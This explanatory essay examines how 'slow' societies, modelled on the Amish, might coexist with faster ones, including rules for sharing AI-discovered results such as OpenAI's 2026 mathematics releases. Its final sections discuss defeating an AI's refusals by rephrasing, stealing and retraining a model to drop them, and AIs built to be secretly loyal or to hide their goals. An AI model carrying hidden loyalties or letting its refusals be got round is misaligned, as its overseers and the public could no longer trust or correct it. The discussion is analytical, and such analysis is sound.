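The Amish, a Christian group known for travelling by horse and buggy, are the best-known people who adopt technology slowly on purpose. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the Amish population of North America at 421,200, divided into 3,285 church districts of about 20 to 40 households each. Each district has its own rules, called the Ordnung. According to the college's *Regulations*, these are usually unwritten, and members affirm them twice a year.

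The historian Steven Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, describes how an Amish district decides on a new technology. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can't decide for them, but he manages the agenda, so he can delay a change or ignore one that is already spreading. Members talk informally and pay attention to what neighbouring districts think. Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* explains that a church may also allow a device for a while before ruling on it, or wait to see how it affects another district. Having thousands of small, separate communities lets each one learn from the others' mistakes.

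The Amish mostly ask what a device would do to their community. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s, then collectively disconnected them in 1910 after gossip over the lines caused quarrels. Families later shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes.

Mobile phones with internet access were harder to deal with, because they fit in a pocket. An Amish businessman warned young people in 2014 that such phones let people make choices in private, even though they need others' help to choose well. Some churches have responded by approving deliberately inconvenient equipment. Lindsay Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology In Without Letting It Take Over*, describes the "black-box phone", a landline telephone that connects to the mobile network and runs off a car's cigarette lighter. It let the roughly 100 construction crews that left one settlement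 every day make calls, but it is too bulky to carry around, it can't send texts or go online, and the whole crew shares it. A worker could still hide a smartphone, but would no longer have work calls as a good excuse for owning one.

### How they deal with breaches

Ems, who studied Amish communities for three years, repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it. One was a minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account. Ems doesn't regard this as exploiting loopholes, because members adapt technology to their needs in constant conversation with family and church. That is probably true of many, but she relied heavily on interviews with about 30 prominent Amish people, who had reason to describe their communities kindly. Her earlier study, *Amish Workarounds* (2014), mentions a phone charger beside a couple's bed, although most traditional, or Old Order,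 Amish communities keep telephones out of the house.

When leaders do object, they start with a visit. Amish America's *Why do the Amish practice shunning?* explains that a member who confesses may spend up to six weeks under a temporary ban, after which the church forgives the offence. According to Elizabethtown College's *Church Discipline*, the congregation can vote to excommunicate members who keep refusing to confess, after which other members may not eat with them or accept rides or goods from them. Excommunicated members can return at any time if they confess and change their ways.

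AI is already reaching people who live under this system. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* relays a *New York Magazine* report about Holmes County, Ohio, where a young man whose church bans smartphones called ChatGPT from a flip phone to research an excavating machine. A local historian estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish have internet access and fewer than a tenth of those have tried generative AI. That would be fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000.

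One of them, a minister named Daniel Wengerd, gave his wife a Valentine's note written with ChatGPT. She found it so eloquent, and so unlike him, that she asked whether he had written it himself, and he confessed. People who know each other well can sometimes spot an enhancement without an inspector, though she might not have noticed if he had become slightly more eloquent each year.

### Why most Amish children stay

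About 85 percent of people born Amish stay Amish, the demographer Cory Anderson told Penn State. This is impressive for a group that lives so close to a faster society. But the Amish are growing mainly because they have about 6.1 children per woman. At that birth rate, they could lose two thirds of each generation and still replace themselves.

A slow society with ordinary birth rates would be much more fragile. At the national average of 1.5 children per woman, it would shrink by a quarter each generation even if nobody left. If 15 percent of each generation also left, each would be about 36 percent smaller than the last, and the fourth would be about a quarter the size of the first. Ending death, as the LessWrong commenter hoped, would mostly solve this, because the society would then shrink only when people moved out.

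Hardly any outsiders join the Amish. Anderson and his colleagues found only 154 who had done so in the past 70 or 80 years. The Amish don't turn people away, but converts have to learn an entirely new way of life.

### The country around them

The Amish refuse military service and depend on American police and courts to protect them. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists exemptions from the draft, the requirement to attend school until sixteen, and social security. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that the state couldn't make Amish children attend school after the eighth grade. These arrangements depend on American law, and a less tolerant government could withdraw them.

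The Amish also earn much of their living from the faster society. A business owner named Amos told Ems that customers who couldn't reach him straight away would go elsewhere. He and his partners had lost about $200,000 through underpricing before they installed a computerised sales system in their shop. Maggie Harrison Dupré reports in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that the owner of a metal-fabrication company in Holmes County said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail.

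The Amish in these cases came under pressure to speed up because their customers had got used to quicker answers, though nobody forced them to. A boundary that stops faster people from giving orders to slower ones would not remove this pressure unless the slow society could also support itself without trading with the faster one.

### Gates that open every thousand years

Neal Stephenson's novel *Anathem* (2008) imagines much stricter boundaries. On a planet much like Earth, scholars live in walled communities without computers or most other advanced tools. Some communities open their gates every year, and others every 10, 100 or 1,000 years. Outside, people drive cars and use something like the internet, and their technology has barely changed in 3,700 years. The novel makes the design questions concrete, though it can't show that such a system would work.

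The walls mainly protect the outside world from the scholars, whose predecessors' discoveries helped cause a catastrophe. The LessWrong commenter wanted boundaries to protect slow people from fast ones, and Stephenson's do this by locking up the people most likely to speed things up. Even so, the scholars' inventions provoke outsiders to attack their communities three times. The first attack follows the invention of a new kind of matter, and the second follows advances in genetic engineering. After each of these two attacks, the authorities take away more of the scholars' tools.

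How often the gates should open depends on how quickly the two sides' abilities diverge. Suppose one side stands still and the other doubles its abilities every ten years. The faster side is 7 percent ahead after one year, twice as capable after ten, and 1,024 times as capable after a hundred. Frequent openings keep the shock small but let the faster side influence the slower one constantly. Gates that open once in a thousand years work in the novel only because technology outside them has almost stopped advancing.

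*Anathem* also has a secret cheat, a scholar named Orolo who uses a forbidden video camera to study a strange object in the sky. His community expels him in the ceremony that gives the book its title. The object turns out to be an alien spaceship, so by enforcing its rule the community has lost one of the few people who had noticed the danger. The aliens have better technology than anyone on the planet, and the authorities have to ask the scholars for help.

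### Leaving the competition to machines

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in 2021 that people could slow down without falling behind. He distinguished deliberation, in which people work out what they want and who they want to become, from competition, which pushes them to become whatever wins. Two rivals could pause their competition while they deliberate, but they would have to stop economic development as well as fighting, since wealth gained now could become an advantage later.

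Christiano would prefer each person or group to have an AI that earns money, defends them and gathers influence at full speed, while the people themselves think and change slowly. Later they would tell the AI how to use what it had gained. A slow village could then be as rich and well defended as a fast city, which would answer the sceptic's point about firearms. The plan depends on AIs reliably serving the people they work for. Otherwise, competition could favour whatever goals the most capable AIs happen to have.

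Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about these questions for many years, doubts that people would think well without competition. He points out that many of today's standards of evidence and argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because other societies were conquered or had to keep up. People also use beliefs, like clothes, to show loyalty or intelligence, so beliefs can change with fashion. If a society sheltered from competition came to believe nonsense this way, no outside pressure would force it to notice.

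Dai guessed that poor deliberation could waste more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed about 20 percent. He attributed half of that to mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and thought competition might prevent about half of those. Neither had much evidence. Christiano saw little sign that societies get permanently stuck, but he agreed that removing competition was a frightening step. Among other things, he suggested keeping harmless forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

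Bubbles could compete in that way if people were free to move between them. A society whose children kept leaving would have a strong reason to find out why. But people can only choose a better society if they know it exists. A boundary that spares people in a slow village from constant comparison with faster people could also keep them from seeing that their village has gone wrong.

### When the fastest keep leaving

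Free movement could also break a bubble apart. Suppose ten people prefer speeds from 1 to 10, and their bubble moves at the average of its members' preferred speeds. Leaving is hard, so a member leaves only when the bubble is more than 3 points slower than they would like.

| Round | Members' preferred speeds | Bubble's speed | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 9 and 10 |
| 2 | 1 to 8 | 4.5 | 8 |
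| 3 | 1 to 7 | 4 | Nobody |

The member who prefers 8 was content at first, and leaves only because the departure of the two fastest has slowed everyone else down. With n members left, the average is (n + 1)/2, so the fastest is (n − 1)/2 points above it. If members tolerate a gap of m, the departures stop when

(n − 1)/2 ≤ m, which means n ≤ 2m + 1.

Lowering the tolerance from 3 to 1 reduces the number of people who remain from seven to three. If people could move freely and wanted exactly their own speed, each would end up alone. Most would presumably miss having company, though one person in the 2023 discussion looked forward to a private simulated world without almost all of humanity.

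The three who left prefer 8, 9 and 10, so they can form a stable bubble at speed 9. A founding charter that fixed the bubble's speed could also prevent the chain of departures. If the original bubble had fixed its speed at 5.5, the two fastest members would still have left, but the one who prefers 8 would have stayed.

Slow members can leave too. If everyone more than 3 points from the average left in the first round, members 1, 2, 9 and 10 would leave, and the other six would stay together with an average of 5.5. In an Amish settlement in northern Indiana, the slowest members left and the others sped up. Ems recounts an earlier study of the settlement, where many churches accepted kerosene refrigerators in the 1980s. One conservative bishop lost his position, and a small group left to form a stricter community in southern Michigan. Each such departure removes votes against the next device.

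### Cheating inside a bubble

Sorting by speed removes people who want to go faster for its own sake, but not those who want to be the cleverest person in a slow society. Similarly, the Enhanced Games may not attract athletes who want people to think they won without drugs. In the sorting example, the fastest member might accept a gap of 4 or 5 points if it came with the highest rank. The people most tempted to cheat may therefore be among those who choose to stay in the bubble.

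Cheaters are easier to notice in a small society, but cheating is also more rewarding there, since a modest advantage is enough to come first among 30 households. Some religious communities want to add technical barriers. Louis Keene reported in *The Forward* that senior Haredi (strictly Orthodox Jewish) rabbis had met in Lakewood, New Jersey, to plan a communal fast over the dangers of AI, followed by steps such as blocking text-message access to it. A filter may stop someone from using AI on impulse, but it does little to stop someone who buys a second phone.

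### Children who didn't choose

The Amish let their children decide as adults whether to join the church. Most who join take their vows between 18 and 22, according to Elizabethtown College's *Religious Rituals*, and those who leave before baptism face no church discipline. But by then they have usually had only eight years of schooling, in classrooms that Nolt describes as having little more technology than a clock, a stove and a water pump. Some of the 85 percent who stay may do so because they are poorly prepared for any other life.

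In *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, Justice William Douglas objected that the court was deciding the case on the parents' religious beliefs. One of the three children had testified that she shared those beliefs, and he thought the court should also have heard from the other two. A slow bubble would face the same objection whenever it denied a child something that children elsewhere had.

An AI could make the choice fairer in one respect than it is for the Amish, because an 18-year-old who left a slow bubble could ask for the missing education and get it almost immediately. Moving from a fast society to a slow one might be harder. Someone whose parents gave them a much faster mind at age five might never be able to enjoy village life or know what they would have been like without it. A slow childhood would then leave more choices open than a fast one, provided that slow children got the same protection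 from illness and death.

### Leaving and coming back

The right to leave protects people who are unhappy or badly treated, but it can also protect cheats. In the earlier calculation, Anna preferred moving to a faster society over cheating once inspections succeeded more than a third of the time. That assumed she would have a life worth 6 points if caught. If she could move away after being caught and still get 12, cheating would be worth an average of 15 − 3p, where p is the chance of being caught. That is more than 12 unless inspectors catch every cheat, so she would do better to cheat first and leave only if caught.

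The Amish treat people who leave after taking a vow much more harshly than people who leave before taking one. Someone who walks away at 17 can still eat with the family, while someone excommunicated at 30 may not. This deters people from making a promise they don't intend to keep, but it also punishes anyone who sincerely changes their mind later, and Ems says that shunning can be devastating. A secular bubble might use a milder rule, such as making exposed cheats wait a few years before a faster society would admit them. But a long wait would trap people who had other reasons to leave.

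Returning is harder to arrange. An Amish person who comes back can give up the car, but someone who has spent ten years in a fast society can't unlearn what they learned there. If the slow bubble lets them keep their new abilities, leaving and returning becomes a legal way to get ahead of the neighbours. The bubble could refuse to readmit them, or ask them to reverse any enhancement, if that were possible. It could also let them keep the enhancement if they disclose it, which would at least stop them from passing it off as natural talent.

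### Faster societies that become stronger

A slow society could solve all of these problems and still disappear if a faster one wanted its land. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives farming as an example of a change that competition imposed. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win fights over it. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. Probably few people would have chosen that future for humanity, but over thousands of years nearly everyone became farmers.

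Assadi identifies three conditions that could let people escape such pressure. The first is a world government that can forbid practices that give an advantage but nobody wants. The United States does something like this for the Amish within its borders. A government protecting slow bubbles would have to remain stronger than the fastest bubble, so it would need to keep up with the fastest technology. The slow societies would depend on its goodwill for as long as they lasted.

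The second is strong coordination among many independent groups. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They policed the system themselves. Fast societies could similarly agree to leave slow ones alone and watch each other for violations. But each fisher in Alanya had something to lose if the system collapsed, whereas a fast society might lose very little by taking over a slow one. It would have more reason to hold back if the other fast societies saw the takeover as a threat to themselves.

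The third condition is a defensive advantage strong enough that a society can ignore its competitors and survive. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where the sea protected hunter-gatherers until sailors learned to cross it. British colonisation in the 19th century then brought diseases that killed most of the islanders. The people of North Sentinel Island still reject contact, but better ships have weakened the sea's protection, so they now rely partly on a tolerant Indian government whose law keeps visitors away.

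Assadi thinks it is hard to see how people could avoid a future shaped by competition if all three conditions failed. The chance of such a future is then at least the chance that they all fail. If someone put the chance of having no world government at 70 percent, the chance of then having no strong coordination at 60 percent, and the chance of then having no strong defensive advantage at 70 percent, the result would be

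0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.29.

Those numbers are only an illustration, and Assadi doesn't argue for any particular estimate. The true chance could be higher, because a world government might exist but decide not to protect anyone.

Christiano's separation of deliberation from competition would give a slow society a kind of defensive advantage if its AI could match those of faster societies. The AI would need comparable computing power and resources, which a village that stayed out of the early race might not have. Christiano also points out that rivals can more easily agree to treat each other well while neither knows who will end up stronger. A slow society would therefore do best to negotiate its guarantees early, while the faster ones still need its land, workers or votes.

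## Rules on passing on an AI's answers

People in a slow society would have an AI that could settle many of their open questions overnight. The LessWrong commenter suggested two ways to handle this. Everyone could tell the AI not to reveal the Theory of Everything, a single theory covering all the basic forces of physics, because people would now have enough time to find it themselves. Or the AI could tell anyone who asked, but then prevent them from spoiling it for others.

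The suggestion about spoilers is an answer-sharing rule, which sets who may pass on knowledge obtained from an advanced AI, and when. It treats physics like a detective novel, where a reader may skip to the last page as long as they don't reveal the ending. This allows for people who don't enjoy searching for answers or can't bear to wait.

The opposite rule would be to send every answer to everyone at once. Plan A applies a similar rule to AI research, because a company that must publish its methods can't keep a head start.

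### What each rule costs

Suppose Anna, Ben and three friends are all trying to prove the same theorem. Each gets 4 points of enjoyment from the search, and whoever finds the proof gets 10 points of credit. If they are equally good, each can expect

4 + 10/5 = 6.

Now Anna asks the AI. If she admits it and drops out, she loses the enjoyment and the chance of credit, but she can still use the proof in her other work, which is worth 3 points to her while nobody else has it. The other four can each expect 4 + 10/4, or 6.5 points. But if Anna tells nobody, uses the proof for a year and then announces it as her own, she gets 13 points.

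| | Anna | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone searches | 6 | 6 |
| Anna asks, admits it and keeps the proof to herself | 3 | 6.5 |
| Anna asks and later poses as the discoverer | 13 | 4 |
| Everyone gets the AI's proof at once | 0 | 0 |

If listeners must keep the AI's answers to themselves, others can still search for those answers and, if Anna is honest, have a chance of credit. But Anna then has private knowledge that she could pass off as her own discovery. Publishing everything the AI says would prevent this, but it would leave nobody anything to search for. Honest listeners also do worse than people who search, so under a rule of silence, mainly very curious people and cheats would choose to listen.

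The bottom row leaves out the usefulness of the proof itself. Suppose that having it is worth w points a year to each person, and that finding it without the AI would take T years. Publication then gives everyone wT points they would otherwise miss, and it is better for the group when

wT > 6.

If the search takes ten years, waiting for a theorem worth 0.1 points a year loses only 1 point, so the friends should keep looking. Waiting for a cancer treatment worth 2 points a year loses 20, and it would be hard to defend keeping the treatment quiet so that researchers could enjoy finding it. A group could therefore use different rules for different questions, but it would have to guess w before anyone had seen the answer, and mathematics sometimes becomes useful long after its discovery.

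### Posing as the discoverer

Anna can break the rule of silence undetected by announcing the AI's proof as her own, however loyal the other four are. A correct proof reads the same whoever found it. Her friends could ask for her early drafts and failed attempts, but the AI could write those too. More subtly, she could offer Ben half the idea over dinner, let him finish it and share the credit.

Honest listeners are a risk as well. If 100 people have heard the answer and each has a 1 percent chance a year of letting it slip, the chance that at least one does so within a year is

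1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

One slip can spoil the search for everyone, perhaps even if the listener reveals no details. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes adding his best theorem, without a proof, to the last slide of his final invited talk. He hoped that some young mathematician would work it out properly. He later decided that this had been stupid, because claiming the result had removed anyone else's incentive to write it up. A listener who says only that the Theory of Everything exists and is beautiful might similarly remove others' incentive to search for it.

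### Tartaglia's secret

Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century had good reasons to hide their methods. They challenged one another to public contests, in which each set problems for the other, and a winner could attract students and a paid post. Around 1515, Scipione del Ferro of Bologna found out how to solve equations of the form x³ + px = q, where p and q are positive. He never published the method, but before he died in 1526 he taught it to a pupil, Antonio Maria Fior. In modern notation, it is

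x = ∛(√((q/2)² + (p/3)³) + q/2) − ∛(√((q/2)² + (p/3)³) − q/2).

For x³ + 6x = 20, this gives about 2.73 − 0.73, which is 2. Anyone can check the answer, since 8 + 12 = 20. Someone with such a method can therefore prove that they have it without revealing it.

In 1535, Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher in Venice. Each set the other thirty problems, and all of Fior's required del Ferro's method. Tartaglia had heard that Fior had a secret, worked out a method himself shortly before the deadline, and solved all thirty in about two hours. Fior did badly on Tartaglia's more varied problems because he had relied on someone else's answer, which didn't cover them. A person with secret access to an AI would be harder to expose this way, because they could ask it those questions too.

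Tartaglia kept the method to himself. In 1539, the Milanese physician and mathematician Gerolamo Cardano persuaded him to share it and, by Tartaglia's account, swore never to publish it. Cardano's student Lodovico Ferrari soon found a way to solve equations containing x⁴, but it relied on the solution of the cubic, so he couldn't publish it without revealing what Cardano had promised to keep secret. Someone who had heard the Theory of Everything would have the same problem with every discovery they built on it.

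In 1543, Cardano and Ferrari saw del Ferro's papers in Bologna. Since del Ferro had solved the equation first, Cardano decided that he was free to publish despite his oath. He published the method, still called Cardano's formula, in *Ars Magna* (1545). The book gave proofs, extended the method to other kinds of cubic and included Ferrari's result. Cardano credited both del Ferro and Tartaglia, but Tartaglia accused him of breaking his oath anyway.

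Tartaglia had a fair complaint, but mathematics gained more from the book than from thirty years of secrecy. The quarrel also shows that a promise of silence can easily fail when an answer has two sources. A listener who promised not to repeat an AI's answer could later claim, perhaps truthfully, to have found the same thing in an old notebook.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. On 21 September it announced, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The model had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI was still discussing how best to tell mathematicians about this progress. Until it released the details, a student could spend weeks on a problem without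 knowing whether OpenAI already had the answer.

OpenAI asked for advice from AGMAI, a group of nine mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The company had approached some of them about setting up an advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that the members take no payment and are free to criticise OpenAI in public. They can't make decisions for the company.

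The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which says that AI companies should release significant results as soon as possible, but ideally stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. This is almost the exact opposite of the LessWrong commenter's rule, which would let people ask the AI as long as they told nobody.

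The difference makes sense because the commenter imagined a relaxed society where one listener's private knowledge did little harm. Working mathematicians have careers to protect, and a company that withheld its answers could let them waste years.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that they fell into 372 groups and that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so roughly one attempt in eleven led to a publication. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts.

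OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on AGMAI's advice. OpenAI followed some of that advice more closely than the rest.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI released on 6 October |
|---|---|
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Its own repository on GitHub, while it looked for alternatives |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
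| The time and cost of each result | Estimates of computing, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Computer-checkable proofs where possible | Proofs in the checking language Lean for many results |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on the problems it had attempted |

AGMAI also wanted companies to search the literature and cite earlier papers containing the same ideas, even if the model had found those ideas by itself. OpenAI promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases. This promise is modest, because its model could presumably have done much of the searching before publication.

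### Credit, students and lost landmarks

Terence Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, had already posted a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They complained that companies were rushing to announce solutions without a proper write-up or enough credit to earlier work. People had used famous problems to measure how well they understood a subject. Solving one used to mean somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying until students could learn them. The medallists feared that large numbers of machine-made true-or-false verdicts would interrupt this process.

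*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration by 18 September. In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thought the objections would look worse with time. He pointed out that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb, so a whole community may have to interpret an AI's proof too. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agreed with the complaint about the companies but denied that mathematicians had taken good care of their students and ideas before AI arrived.

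Students probably have the most to lose. A supervisor often gives a student a problem because working on it will teach them something, and the answer may matter little to anyone else. *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, quotes Kwon Hyun-woo, a doctoral student at Brown University, who worries that a chatbot is too strong a temptation for students who should be struggling through exercises. He says it quickly gives them one solution when they could have looked at the problem in several ways.

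The temptation exists even without OpenAI's unreleased model. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes giving three problems from a published list in Anderson's field to AI models that anyone can use. The models struggled with one but produced solutions to the other two in a couple of hours each. Anderson supplied no mathematics and mostly told them to keep going. He now calls such a list "a bullseye painted on your field", though these lists also give graduate students problems to work towards.

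His experiment also weakens the case for a rule of silence. Even if Ben never hears the AI's answer, a stranger can use the AI to solve his problem and publish the result before he does. The rule protects a search only if everyone who could ask the AI has agreed to it.

Some mathematicians have begun to protect their work by sharing less of it. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, writes that some colleagues have told him they will stop posting papers online before publication, and that trainees have rushed papers out for fear that someone else would carry out a strategy they had already described. He now tells his own students to be careful about sharing unfinished work. Fast, easy proofs could bring back some of the secrecy of Tartaglia's time, with researchers guarding early ideas that they used to discuss informally.

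Some people doubt that those habits ever went away. András Juhász of the University of Oxford writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he has always hesitated before discussing his projects. Some mathematicians were upset that OpenAI joined in after hearing rumours of progress by two researchers, Alpöge and Buckmaster. Juhász distinguishes this kind of competition from failing to give credit or misusing something told in confidence, which he says mathematicians themselves do more often than they like to admit.

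He also argues against reserving certain problems for humans. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but insist that the human process of running experiments is what really matters. In his view, people who want to keep AI away from important problems should explain how doing so benefits the public. This is the case of a high w in the earlier calculation, and his argument is convincing for results that are likely to be useful. It is less convincing for the many small problems that supervisors give to students, where the public may gain more from another trained mathematician than from getting the answer ten years sooner.

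### OpenAI's shepherds

OpenAI tried another approach on 26 October, when it announced three more results. One settled the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room a needle needs to turn in every direction. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are for computers to solve. The third concerned quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together.

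The company now described its manuscripts as "raw research data" in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It had asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who would organise groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Verge, explains what they chose:

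- OpenAI released the mathematics in full and left researchers to organise their own efforts to understand it.
- It would set up an outside group to interpret the computer science.
- It held back the physics until an outside team had decided how to publish it.

The physics result comes closest to the commenter's Theory of Everything, and it was the one OpenAI held back. The delay was meant to help people understand an answer the AI had already found, not to save it for those who wanted to find it themselves.

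Several researchers who spoke to The Verge resented OpenAI for choosing the experts who would control the process. They had a point, since AGMAI had recommended that AI companies pay for the work of understanding but let mathematicians direct it. The mathematics release fits that advice better than the other two.

OpenAI committed to rather little on 26 October. It called the shepherds an experiment for this release and set no limit on how many problems it would solve or how quickly. TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz* reports that Altman has refused to slow the flow of papers. OpenAI's firmer commitments involve money and access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that in mid-October the company pledged $5 million towards a $15 million effort with Anthropic and the Simons Foundation to pay mathematicians who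 evaluate AI-produced research. A month later, it offered 200,000 researchers free use of its leading models. The offer narrows the gap in access to AI, but it also makes 200,000 more people able to answer somebody else's thesis question.

### Proposals to label, delay or seal

Most proposals so far concern labels. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) has built a separate website where mathematicians can examine AI-generated results, correct them and work out who contributed what. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) wants authors to disclose what they used AI for, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof. These labels depend on people telling the truth, so they have the same weakness as the disclosure rules that students and office workers ignore.

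Guo has a more radical idea that doesn't depend on honesty. He would give no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Let C be the credit for finding the proof in the example with Anna. She gets 3 + C by posing as the discoverer and can expect 4 + C/5 from an honest search, so posing pays only if

3 + C > 4 + C/5, which means C > 1.25.

If the credit falls from 10 points to nothing, Anna would rather search honestly and enjoy herself. But everyone who searches honestly also loses the 2 points of credit they could have expected before. Amateurs might accept that, but young mathematicians need credit to get jobs, so universities would have to reward something else. Guo suggests choosing good problems and creating new concepts. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians who met at a summit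 in October appealed more broadly for universities to change what they reward and put students and early-career researchers first.

Auffinger looks to biology for a model. Under the Bermuda Principles of 1996, laboratories in the Human Genome Project usually released DNA sequences within a day. This helped other researchers but put the laboratories that produced the sequences at a disadvantage, because rivals could publish an analysis of the data first. In 2003, scientists meeting in Fort Lauderdale agreed that others could use the data freely but should let its producers publish the first full analysis.

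Auffinger doesn't know what the right equivalent for mathematics would be. One possibility is to publish an AI's proof at once but reserve the first full explanation for students who were already working on the problem. They would lose the discovery but still get a paper. The reservation would depend on good manners, as the one in Fort Lauderdale largely did, and someone would have to check which students had already been working on the problem.

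An AI company could also seal a proof for a few years and let people keep searching for one. It could use a system like that of the French Academy of Sciences, which has accepted sealed, dated envelopes since the eighteenth century so that researchers could later prove they had an idea first. But nobody prominent seems to have asked for finished proofs to stay secret so that humans can find them. Mathematicians who dislike the flood of AI proofs mostly want AI kept away from some problems altogether, or want companies to stop testing unreleased models on them. This is understandable, because searching is much less appealing when everyone knows the answer has already been found.

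### Secrets that protect everyone's passwords

Some answers might have to stay secret for a different reason. Suppose two AI companies, working separately, both found a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects online passwords and bank transfers.

If a rule required every answer to go to everyone at once, criminals would get the method of attack before banks and governments could replace the algorithms. People who find a security flaw usually tell whoever can fix it and publish the details later. This secrecy can end once everyone has switched to algorithms without the weakness, because the method then endangers mainly old messages that somebody has stored. For people who wanted to find the Theory of Everything themselves, secrecy would have no similar end point, because they would need it to last until they succeeded.

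If two companies could find the weakness separately, the secret might not last long. Suppose somebody else has a 10 percent chance each month of finding it too, and replacing the algorithms takes seven months. The chance that nobody else has found it by then is

0.9^7 ≈ 48%.

A public warning could raise the monthly risk, because attackers would learn from it that there is something to find. It might still be worth giving, since people are slow to replace working software without one. Stopping the research wouldn't remove the danger, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

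An exception for dangerous answers also brings back the private lead that publication was supposed to remove. The two companies, and any government they told, would know something about the world's locks that everyone else didn't. They might use that knowledge only to fix the locks, but outsiders couldn't check. A society that published its AI's answers would have to trust somebody to hear them all first and decide which were too dangerous to share.

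## Having the AI itself refuse secret requests

In the LessWrong commenter's example, a person secretly asks an AI for 20 extra IQ points. The plan works only if the AI grants the request and keeps it secret, so the AI could stop it by refusing to do either. If one advanced AI supplies every enhancement, a society could have it built to refuse any enhancement its members have agreed to forgo, and nobody would have to catch cheats afterwards.

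Inspectors may find a cheat too late to take the advantage away, but if the AI refuses Anna's secret request, she never gets the advantage. And since everybody knows that the AI refuses such requests, Ben's neighbours have less reason to suspect him when he does well.

The AI could instead grant Anna's request and announce it. Ben would then ask for the same, and both would end up with 6 points instead of 10, so Anna wouldn't ask if she expected the announcement. But if she asks anyway, she gets the enhancement and the agreement may start to break down, whereas a refusal leaves both at 10.

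A harder choice is whether the AI should report requests it refuses. If it does, people may be afraid to ask about embarrassing but harmless things, such as a failing memory. If it doesn't, a cheat can keep rephrasing the request without penalty. If a disguised request gets past the AI once in a thousand attempts, someone who tries twice a day has about a 52 percent chance of succeeding within a year. The AI could become stricter with people who keep trying, but only if it keeps a record of what everyone asks.

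### When another AI says yes

A cheat needs only one willing supplier. If each supplier has a 95 percent chance of sticking to the rule, the chance that all of them do is 77 percent with five suppliers and 36 percent with twenty. A supplier that secretly agreed to help would also attract the customers the others turned away, and those customers would have no reason to report it. The suppliers would therefore face much the same temptation as Anna.

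An AI's refusal does less to prevent cheating when rival companies are close behind. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a scenario in which the leading company has two rivals only a month behind it. If the leader's AI refused to help someone cheat, that person might have to wait only a month for a rival's AI that would help.

Someone could also steal an AI and retrain the copy to stop refusing. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from Kokotajlo's group, Chinese spies copy a leading American model's 2.5 terabytes in pieces from 25 servers. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the plan would prevent such a theft by giving data centres connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

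To make the theft of a 2.5-terabyte model take ten years, a data centre would have to limit its outgoing traffic to about 8 kilobytes a second. That is roughly 1,300 words of English a second, shared among all its customers. A model a thousand times larger would allow a thousand times more traffic, but the limit is still better suited to an AI that does research than to one that answers a whole society's questions.

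An AI's owner doesn't need to steal it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a chief executive could have AI systems built that are secretly loyal to him and pass this loyalty on to the systems they help build. Researchers have already built experimental AIs that hide their goals until they can act on them. Forethought is worried about people seizing power, but the same method would work for an owner who only wants to be cleverer than everyone else. In the more hopeful of the two endings of *AI 2027*, everybody has enough to live on, yet even the richest tycoons rank below the few people who control the AIs.

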